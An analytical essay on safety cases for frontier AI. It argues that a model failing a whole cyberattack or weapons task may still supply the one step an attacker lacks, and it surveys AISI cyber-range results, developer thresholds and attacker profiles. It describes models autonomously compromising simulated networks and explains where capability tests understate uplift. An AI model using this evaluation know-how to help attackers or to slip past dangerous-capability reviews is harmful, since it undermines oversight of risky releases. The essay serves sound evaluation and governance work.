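# Arguing that an AI model cannot supply the steps an attacker is missing

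## Inability arguments and what failure at a whole task shows

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and more recently for self-driving cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since about 2024, AI developers and governments have taken up the method to justify the release of powerful AI models, particularly where the worry is that someone might use a model for a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon.

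The simplest case for releasing a model is an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm even without safeguards. This argument usually rests on a whole-task claim, which is that the model cannot complete the harmful task from start to finish. But an attacker may only need help with the part he can't do himself. The missing-step claim is therefore that the model cannot supply any step that a plausible attacker lacks. This is much harder to support, but it matters because a model that fails at the whole task may still be able to supply a missing step.

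### What goes into a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objective states what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In their illustration, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people is one in ten million or higher. Arguments explain why the objective holds, evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies, such as who has access to the model. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody has argued convincingly that it is safe. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners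 think they do.

Authors often draw the argument as a tree, in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world. Claims range from vague ones near the top ("the model cannot help cyberattackers") to specific ones near the bottom ("the model scored below this mark on that test"). An argument links lower claims to a higher one. It may split the higher claim into parts, or substitute a claim about something similar that is easier to measure, such as performance on a set of exercises instead of performance against real systems. Each split needs a side-claim that the parts are complete, and each substitution needs a side-claim that the substitute is fair. Careful authors also include defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim could fail despite the evidence for it.

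In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguished inability arguments from control arguments. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that the model might well be able to cause one, but safeguards around it prevent this. For example, a model could develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had unrestricted internet access, but a monitoring system prevents that access. (Their two other types of argument rest on the model's own good behaviour and on the word of credible AI advisers.) A control argument may therefore depend entirely on a monitoring system that would add nothing to an inability argument.

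Inability arguments suit weak models best. According to *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to write, confidence in such an argument should fall as a model's test scores approach the threshold for dangerous capability. Doubts about whether the tests measure the right thing, or whether the threshold is in the right place, hardly matter for a weak model. Near the threshold, they decide whether the argument holds, and the developer also needs an argument from safeguards.

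Feakins and colleagues object more generally to this style of argument. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes failed to crash. I think the comparison is fair to most inability arguments, which are made after the model is built and rely almost entirely on tests it failed.

### The cyber template, from the top down

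*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks in enough detail for others to copy. Its top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which is left qualitative because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for such models. The argument then splits by domain (cyber, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and so on), with a side-claim that the list is complete and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template develops only the cyber branch.

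That branch splits into attacks of known types and attacks of new types that AI might make possible. Developers cannot test for attacks nobody has thought of, so the part about new types relies on monitoring after release and on procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters here: harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues also criticize the structure, because the evidence is attached directly to the claim with no argument connecting them.

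For known types of attack, the developer lists risk models, each combining an actor, a means of harm and a target, and tests at least the easiest of them. In the worked example, a technical non-expert discovers and exploits vulnerabilities (weaknesses that let an intruder in) in critical national infrastructure. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst or an engineer, has some technical skill, little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The cybersecurity apprentice, one tier up, has the same money and time but one to three years of professional experience. In this scheme, "cannot uplift" means that with the model's help, the non-expert still does not reach the level of the apprentice or of anyone above.

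The next level down consists of proxy tasks, exercises that stand in for the real attack. The template has one set of capture-the-flag challenges for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The developer must show that the exercises predict real skill and that the pass marks separate one tier of actor from the next, ideally by having people from each tier attempt the exercises with only internet search. The developer then presents the test results and claims that the testers drew out the model's best performance. The lowest-level claim is roughly that the model did not beat the apprentice's score on the discovery exercises.

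The risk model concerns what a person achieves with the model's help, but the bottom claim concerns the model's own score. Goemans and colleagues allow for trials in which people work with the model, but these are expensive and hard to do well, and the setup they develop in detail is an automated test with some human oversight. Their other reason for using automated tests is that an attacker with technical skills could build an agent on top of the model that does better than he would by chatting with it. Still, they acknowledge that a total score may not represent the full breadth of what a model can do. A model could score below the apprentice in total but far above the apprentice on one kind of exercise, which might be the kind a given attacker needs.

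### Pathways, steps, baselines and uplift

To say this more precisely takes a few terms. A pathway is one ordered set of steps by which an actor could bring about an outcome. The baseline is what the actor could achieve with everything available except the model under assessment, and uplift is the improvement over the baseline that the model gives him. (Goemans and colleagues use "uplift" more narrowly, for a rise to a higher tier. In the wider sense, any improvement counts.)

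Suppose a retired electrician in Leeds wants to reclaim some tax from the Portuguese government but reads no Portuguese. His pathway has four steps, and his baseline includes a dictionary, a search engine and a neighbour who once lived in Porto. An AI assistant can read the form for him, but it is bad at getting records out of his bank and cannot appear before a notary. The chances below are invented, and the last column assumes that he uses the assistant only for steps it does better than he would.

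| Step | The man at his baseline | The assistant alone | The man with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right form | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Read it and fill it in | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Get the bank's records | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Have a notary certify his signature | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| All four, if independent | 15% | 0% | 66% |

The assistant scores zero on a whole-task test, however often the tester repeats it. Yet the assistant raises the man's chance of a refund from about 15% to about 66%, entirely by raising his chance of completing one step by 70 percentage points.

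Let *b* be the actor's baseline chance of completing a step and *m* the model's. A whole-task test estimates the product of the *m*'s. An assisted actor's chance of success is closer to the product of the larger of *b* and *m* at each step, which can be high even when the product of the *m*'s is zero. This formula is crude because it treats the steps as independent and assumes that the actor knows when to trust the model and can use what it gives him. In practice he might do worse than this, or he and the model might do better together at a step than either would alone.

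A whole-task test is the right one when the actor can do none of the steps himself, because every *b* in the formula is then zero and the two products are equal. If the model fails the whole task, that is good evidence that he would fail with its help, provided the testers drew out the model's best performance. The evidence weakens as the actor becomes more capable, because the model's failure matters to him at fewer steps.

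### The 32-step range

AISI's tests of autonomous hacking give a real case. They use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (a more recent version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

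Before April, a developer could have used this range to support a whole-task claim for Opus 4.6, because no model had ever reached the end. But a model that averages 16 steps has completed much of the attack, and whether its failure is reassuring depends on where it got stuck. If it stalled at something that a given attacker finds routine, he could do that part himself and hand the work back to the model. We can't tell from the average where the runs stalled. And because each step depends on earlier ones, a run that stalls halfway provides no information about the model's skill at the later steps.

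AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. The failure was therefore almost no evidence about whether the model could help an attacker who is competent at ordinary IT but knows nothing about industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

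Models can also rank differently on single steps than on a whole chain. In July 2026 AISI reported on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks that test specific skills, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the long ranges. A reviewer who looked only at the ranges would have underestimated how much GLM-5.2 could help with single steps.

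Part of the gap may come from having to join steps together. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the model-evaluation company Irregular, is based on the observation that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that testers need end-to-end scenarios, which seems right for a model that acts alone. When a person is in charge, though, that person may be the one who decides what to do next and notices mistakes. Work can also pass from one party to another partway through. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that used the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. A human attacker could presumably provide a similar head start.

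Success at a whole task is much stronger evidence than failure, since it refutes the inability claim for that task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from December, reports success on a harder range, a network with stronger security and no deliberate route in. Both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, well within the $1,000 budget of the template's non-expert. The range had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the results rule out a whole-task inability claim about the two Astra models on networks like this one. The claim is still possible for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it has the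 same weaknesses as it had for Opus 4.6.

All of these ranges test a model acting alone, so they don't measure how much it helps a person. Help Net Security notes this limit in the December test, where AISI did not measure how much the models could assist a human attacker. The two earlier ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so even a complete run leaves out the start of a real attack. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Opus 4.6's result of 16 steps out of 32 shows that a model can fail at a whole task while doing much of the work in it, but not how much the model would have helped any particular attacker. To measure that, a tester would need to know which of the 32 steps the attacker could already do, and how well he did on the others with and without the model.

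## Wording the claim: from the whole task to the missing step

Before testing a model, a developer has to decide which claim the tests should support. The whole-task claim is about the model alone, while the missing-step and remaining-barrier claims are about a person using the model. The remaining-barrier claim is weaker than the missing-step claim because it allows the model to help an attacker with some steps, as long as the attacker would still fail at another.

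An actor lacks a step if his chance of completing it without the model is below 50%. *L*(*a*, *p*) is the set of steps that actor *a* lacks on pathway *p*, and *L*⁺(*a*, *p*) is the set of those steps for which his chance stays below 50% with the model. The uplift *u*(*a*, *s*) is how much the model raises his chance of completing step *s*. The tolerance *t*(*a*, *s*) is the largest uplift at that step for which the argument still holds. The symbol ∀ means "for every".

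| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-task | The model cannot complete any pathway by itself. | ∀*p*: the model alone fails *p* |
| Missing-step | For every actor, every pathway and every step that the actor lacks, the model's uplift stays within tolerance. | ∀*a* ∀*p* ∀*s* ∈ *L*(*a*, *p*): *u*(*a*, *s*) ≤ *t*(*a*, *s*) |
| Remaining-barrier | For every actor and every pathway, the actor still lacks at least one necessary step when he has the model. | ∀*a* ∀*p*: *L*⁺(*a*, *p*) is not empty |

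A model that can complete a pathway by itself can do every step on it, including any step that some actor lacks. If that actor has the tools the model used, he could hand the step to the model, and his chance of completing it would rise roughly to the model's own. The missing-step claim would then be false unless the tolerance were very generous. So a developer who establishes the missing-step claim also rules out the whole-task ability on every pathway where some actor lacks a step. If nobody lacks a step on a pathway, the missing-step claim is true by default there and puts no limit on the model.

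A model that cannot complete a whole task may still supply the step a person is missing. The assistant in the tax example could not obtain a refund by itself, but it supplied the one step the electrician lacked.

The remaining-barrier claim is weaker than the missing-step claim and stronger than the whole-task claim. The missing-step claim implies it because an actor still lacks all of his missing steps if the model supplies none of them. This assumes that every actor lacks at least one step to begin with, and that no tolerance is large enough to lift him past 50%. The remaining-barrier claim implies the whole-task claim because an actor whose model could do the whole task would have no barrier left.

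### One missing step or two

Both the missing-step claim and the remaining-barrier claim are false for the electrician, who lacked only the ability to read the form. Suppose a woman in Hull is owed the same refund. She can't read Portuguese either, and she is too ill to travel to a notary, so her chance of completing the notary step is 5% with or without the assistant. Her chances at the other steps are the same as his.

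| Chance of a refund | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The electrician | 15% | 66% |
| The woman in Hull | 1% | 4% |
| The woman in Hull, once a notary will work by video | 15% | 66% |

The missing-step claim is false for her too, because the assistant raises her chance of reading the form correctly by the same 70 points. But the remaining-barrier claim is true, since she still can't get her signature certified. Then a notary starts working by video, which raises her chance at that step to 90%. The assistant used to add about 3 percentage points to her chance of a refund and now adds about 50, although the assistant hasn't changed. A developer who relied on the remaining-barrier claim would have no obvious reason to test the assistant again.

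An actor might get the last missing step from a hired specialist, a new recruit, a commercial product or another AI model. Suppose a developer releases a model that supplies the first of an actor's two missing steps, and correctly argues that the actor still lacks the second. A year later, another company's model supplies the second. That company can't truthfully claim that a barrier remains, because the actor's baseline now includes the older model. The older model's safety case is now false too, and its developer may not notice.

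Noticing that a barrier has fallen may not help if the model's weights are public. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it, so its safety case may need more foresight. A claim that a barrier remains is a poor basis for releasing the weights unless the barrier is likely to last as long as people use the model.

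OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. On nuclear weapons, it notes that much of the necessary information is classified and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. This is remaining-barrier reasoning, and fissile material is about as good a barrier as a developer could hope for, since no software can supply it. A remaining-barrier claim also takes much less work to support, because the developer needs only one solid barrier for each actor and pathway and can leave the actor's other missing steps untested.

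### The sub-claims under a missing-step claim

To support a whole-task claim, a developer needs a test of the task and an argument that the test was fair. A missing-step claim requires far more. Three actor profiles and two pathways of eight steps each make 48 actor–step pairs, and if each actor lacks half the steps, 24 of those pairs need their own evidence. The developer also has to defend its lists of actors and steps.

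| Sub-claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| **For the whole argument** | |
| The profiles cover every plausible kind of attacker. | A real attacker has a mix of skills that no profile describes. |
| The pathways cover every route to the harm that these actors could take. | The model opens a route that nobody listed. |
| Each pathway includes every necessary step. | One broad step hides a skill that the actor lacks. |
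| Each actor can already do the steps that the developer leaves untested for him. | He would have failed at one, and the model supplies it. |
| Uplifts that are each within tolerance do not add up to too much. | Several small improvements together make an attack likely. |
| **For each actor–step pair** | |
| Without the model, this actor would succeed about this often. | The testers measured people who were weaker or stronger than the profile. |
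| An uplift of this size at this step is acceptable. | The step matters more to the outcome than the developer assumed. |
| The test is a fair stand-in for the step, and the testers drew out the model's best performance. | An attacker finds a better way to use the model. |
| The measured uplift is within tolerance. | The trial was too small to detect a larger one. |

Goemans and colleagues reduce the work by focusing on the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model can't enable those, they reason, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that a model that fails in an easy scenario would also fail in a harder one. The assumption doesn't hold for missing steps, because a more capable attacker may be missing something the model can easily supply. A novice who wants to attack a power station might lack ten steps, several of them beyond the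 model. An experienced intruder might lack only some knowledge of the plant's equipment, which the model could have learned from manuals. The developer therefore has to test the intruder's missing step separately, even though the intruder is the more advanced attacker.

The list of steps also depends on how the developer describes them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, and multiplies together each phase's chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded. But it treats getting into the network as a phase that can succeed in more than one way, such as phishing (tricking someone into letting the attacker in) or exploiting a vulnerability. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>phish</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>vuln</sub>).

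Suppose an actor would succeed 60% of the time by phishing and 5% of the time through a vulnerability. By trying both, he gets in 62% of the time, so he lacks a technique but not the step of getting in. If the model raises his chance with vulnerabilities to 50%, his chance of getting in rises to 80%. The uplift is 45 points for the technique but 18 for the step. Testing only one technique can also understate the uplift. If the model is bad at exploiting vulnerabilities, a developer can't conclude that it won't help someone get in, because it may be good at phishing.

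Defining "lack" is a harder problem. An actor with a 60% chance of completing each of ten steps lacks none of them under the 50% rule, yet his chance of completing all ten is only 0.6%. A model that raises him to 90% at every step raises his overall chance to 35%, and the missing-step claim remains true because it covers only the steps he lacks. The developer can set the cut-off for lacking a step well above 50%, which means testing more pairs, or can check the actor's chance over the whole pathway as well as at each step. The whole-pathway check seems necessary either way, since no single cut-off will suit both short and long pathways.

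A bad result on one pair refutes the missing-step claim, while supporting it takes good results on every pair and complete lists of actors and routes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." This is probably too pessimistic about a single pair, since a well-run trial with people can provide decent evidence that the uplift is small. It is much more persuasive about the lists, because no test of the model can show that the developer has thought of every actor and route.

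### Attackers who lack nothing

An experienced ransomware gang may already be able to do every step. If so, it has no missing steps, and the missing-step claim is true of it whatever the model can do. (The remaining-barrier claim is false of it, even without the model.) But the gang could still use the model to attack more companies, or to attack them faster.

Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from a pathway as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The missing-step claim limits only *P*, and only through steps that the actor would probably fail. Suppose the gang makes 20 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If the model does enough of the routine work for the gang to make 200 attempts a year, the expected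 harm rises to $200 million, even though *P* stays the same.

In the main calculations by Anterola and colleagues, AI increases the number of attacks and, on some pathways, their chance of success, while the harm from each success stays fixed. The researchers chose the values for illustration, so the calculations aren't evidence of how large either effect is. But they do show that much of the added harm in a risk model can come from effects that a missing-step claim doesn't cover.

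The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, raises the same concern about automation. Human operators' expertise and availability limit the attacks they run with AI help, while an autonomous system could attack many targets at once, around the clock. The report also leaves open how to count uplift that is small for each novice but large across many of them.

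A developer could address this by writing the rate into the outcome. If the outcome is "break into 500 companies in a month", a gang of five that has every other step still lacks the working hours. Labour becomes a missing step, and the developer can test whether the model supplies it. But this covers only the rates that someone thought to write down. It would miss a gang that goes from 20 attacks a year to 200, which is still far below 500 a month. It's safer to add a separate claim that, for every actor, including those who lack no steps, the model does not increase the number of attacks, or the harm from each one, beyond a stated limit.

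### Which claim each company threshold requires

Most large AI developers have published policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Zhang describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, in which the company must apply certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. A company that releases a model without those safeguards is therefore claiming that the model is below the threshold. The wording of the threshold determines what the company has to prove.

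This section draws mainly on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum's list of its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The wording of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, comes from a summary in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Claim that would keep a model below it |
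|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | A speed-and-scale claim, with a whole-task claim and a claim about vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Developing exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or running novel attacks from a high-level goal | Whole-task |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Enabling novices to create known threats | Remaining-barrier |
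| Anthropic, CB-2 | Standing in for world-leading specialists in end-to-end development of novel weapons | Closest to whole-task |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Missing-step and speed-and-scale together, or a direct estimate of harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network | Whole-task |
| Microsoft, cyber, High | Meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability to carry out destructive attacks | Missing-step |

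A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". These bottlenecks limit how many operations people can run, whereas the bottleneck in a missing-step argument is the step that most limits a particular actor. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify an actor, and the framework describes the associated risk as automating and scaling the volume of existing attacks. It gives two examples of removing a bottleneck: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model could supply the one step a novice is missing without doing either.

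*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. The objection is right about the two examples but less clearly right about the threshold, since OpenAI introduces the examples with "including", which leaves room for other ways to remove a bottleneck. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes a little closer to wording the claim in terms of missing steps. Its second cyber tier repeats the phrase about bottlenecks but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which at least specifies an actor whose missing steps a developer could list.

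The Frontier Model Forum uses "bottleneck" in the more familiar sense. It recommends bottleneck assessments, which check whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at tasks such as planning an attack, finding a previously unknown vulnerability, developing complex malware and gaining further privileges inside a system. So a developer may collect evidence one step at a time even where its threshold is about the whole task.

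OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explained the company's Critical threshold in plainer words as meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The threshold therefore describes the whole task of finding flaws and developing exploits, though a person might still have to use the exploits to complete an attack. In August, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. It was still using the High and Critical levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

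A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice who lacks two steps and gets only one from the model still can't create the threat, so on a literal reading the model stays below the threshold. The developer therefore needs only the remaining-barrier claim, that the novice still lacks at least one step, even though that claim can fail if the step becomes available elsewhere. The framework partly makes up for this by measuring help against the tools available in 2021, so a developer can't dismiss a model's help by saying that last year's models already offered it.

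Anthropic's threshold may have moved toward the whole-task claim. Anthropic revised it in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas, the earlier version described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the new one requires that the model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists in end-to-end development. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But if a team lacks a specialist at only one stage, a model that could fill only that gap would fit the earlier description more easily than the new one. This assumes that "end-to-end" means the model must be able to stand in at every stage.

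Anthropic may have no threshold for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's list includes one, but Anterola and colleagues report that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left the exact threshold undecided and that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

Google DeepMind's wording is the broadest in the table, because expected harm can rise through more attempts, a higher chance of success or greater damage. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. Microsoft's wording is the closest to a missing-step claim, because it concerns uplift to a specified actor's ability and its examples of that uplift are single steps, such as developing complex malware.

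### The EU Code and SB 53

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 describe the harms that developers must assess, but let each developer set its own capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy both, and its risk categories follow the Code closely. They cover significantly lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact attackers can achieve. For biological weapons and similar threats, they cover every stage from design to use. A model that supplied one missing step could significantly lower a barrier, so a developer needs the missing-step claim. The cyber category also mentions attack scaling, so the developer also needs a speed-and-scale claim.

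SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Supplying the one step an attacker lacked would surely be a material contribution, but the statute also limits which model actions count. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it counts expert-level assistance. A model can give such assistance at a single step, so the right claim is that the model cannot supply the missing step. For cyberattacks, the statute counts only what the model does without meaningful human oversight, so it would be enough to claim that the model cannot carry out the whole task.

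The words "single incident" also leave out most of the harm from speed and scale. A gang that used a model to carry out a thousand attacks, each causing $2 million in damage, would cause $2 billion in total, but if each attack is a separate incident, none comes close to the $1 billion in the definition.

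## Choosing the actor profiles

The missing-step claim covers every plausible actor, so a developer has to decide who those actors are before listing the steps they lack. An actor profile is a written description of one possible attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A whole-task claim can do without profiles because the model works alone. Some risk models also do without them. For example, Anterola and colleagues give each phase of a cyberattack a chance of success that doesn't depend on the attacker's tier, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A missing-step argument can't make this simplification, because which steps are missing depends on the actor.

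### Six attributes and the test settings they fix

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. One attribute, "technical sophistication", means skill with AI models, while skill at hacking or biology comes under prior knowledge.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it fixes in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing chatbot | Extends what the field thinks possible | How hard the testers work to draw out the model's ability |
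| Prior knowledge | Knows nothing of the field | Has intuitive mastery of it | Who takes part, and which parts of the task the testers do in advance |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster doing everything | An institution of 100 or more | The number of participants, their roles and the number of sessions |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | The software, tools and laboratory equipment |
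| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The computing budget and the number of attempts |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | The length of the test, including time to get used to it |

The number of attempts a test allows can decide its result. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a step on each run, and each run costs $168, the median that Help Net Security reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened range. Suppose also that the runs are independent and that the attacker can tell a success from a failure. An attacker with $1,000 can afford five runs and has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with $50,000 can afford 297 and will almost certainly succeed. A tester who allows only five attempts is therefore implicitly assuming an attacker with a budget of about $1,000.

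The actor's prior knowledge matters most to a missing-step argument. Zhang suggests that testers prepare the parts of the task the actor could already do and give them to the model, so that it doesn't fail at a step where the actor wouldn't have needed its help. For example, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT in AISI's Cooling Tower range. A tester assuming an attacker competent in IT would have started the model at the industrial equipment, which comes after that point.

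That attacker also shows a weakness in the taxonomy. Zhang assigns one tier of knowledge for a whole domain, such as offensive cyber, but no single tier fits a man who is skilled at ordinary IT and ignorant of industrial equipment. A profile for a missing-step argument should rate the attacker's knowledge separately for each field the pathway draws on.

For technical sophistication, Zhang recommends matching the testers' effort to the actor's own skill. To imitate someone in the bottom tier, they might only prompt the model, while for someone near the top they might fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). This approach is risky with an open-weight model, because one expert could fine-tune it for a harmful task and post the result online, where anyone able to type a prompt could use it. It would be safer to test the best version the actor could get, even if he couldn't have made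 it himself.

Zhang works through two examples. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with several months and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal gang of five with better AI skills and at least $50,000, but only a week and little knowledge of its targets. He suggests testing the researcher's case with planning tasks and participants who have expertise in biology, and the gang's case with knowledge retrieval tests over several sessions. A developer could label both attackers "moderately capable" and might then test both cases the same way.

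Tiers are easy to misapply even when they are written down. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, but puts him in the tier for people who run their own models. He describes the gang's infrastructure as rented, but puts the gang in the tier for attackers who own theirs. Either choice could change what the testers provide. A simple precaution is to have two people assign the tiers separately and compare their answers.

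### What developers' policies specify

Zhang also surveyed how twelve AI developers described attackers in their published safety policies, as of April 2026. The most detailed description was from Magic, which builds AI for programming. Its policy describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million in computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could take the participants, duration and budget from that description, but it doesn't specify what equipment the actor has or whether anyone is helping.

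Most of the other policies describe the attacker in less detail. Amazon's cyber attacker has an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations, but no stated budget or deadline. Microsoft explains that, for biological and similar weapons, a medium-skilled actor has a STEM (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) education and an expert has a PhD, but its cyber section mentions "low-skilled" actors without saying what they can do. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". The policies from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker in either domain.

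Several of these companies also promise realistic tests. OpenAI, for example, aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of the model. But a test that is realistic for a state agency doesn't reflect what a lone undergraduate could do, so the promise is hard to check until the company describes the attacker. Two companies could both report that their model gave little help to a low-skilled actor, even though one allowed 5 attempts and the other 100.

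The survey covers mostly companies that keep their weights private. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about. These developers most need good profiles, because they can't withdraw a model after discovering they had the wrong attacker in mind.

### RAND's single scale

A developer that doesn't want to write profiles from scratch could start from the five tiers in RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft. The tiers describe hacking operations, and each sets a rough upper limit. RAND reused them in a later report on protecting AI companies' research insights.

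| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| 2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
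| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

Unlike most of the policies, RAND defines its tiers specifically enough to build a test on. But money, skill, time and staff all rise together, and each tier includes everything the lower ones can do. The scale therefore has no place for an attacker like the graduate researcher, who has plenty of knowledge and almost no money. RAND acknowledges that it simplified several factors into one scale, and advises readers to adjust it where their attacker differs.

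The third tier causes a more serious problem because it contains both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, grouped together because they take a similar level of investment to defend against. RAND scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each tier, using whichever member of the tier was best at that method. This is a sensible precaution for someone defending a network, but it would make a missing-step argument less cautious, because it creates an imaginary attacker with the employee's access and the gang's skills. That attacker lacks very few steps, which would leave the developer very few to test, so the gang and the employee need separate profiles.

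Goemans and colleagues use a finer scale in their cyber template, with seven tiers from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced state. The lowest four tiers all have the same $1,000 budget, so the scale doesn't include a well-funded novice. They also treat their novice, who has no technical skill, as equivalent to RAND's lowest tier, which ranges up to people with some professional expertise. Two companies that both say they tested the lowest tier may therefore have tested quite different people.

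### Whether testing the easiest attacks is enough

The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations of tiers, so every developer has to choose a few. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest risk models, which would usually mean choosing novices. That may be enough for a whole-task claim.

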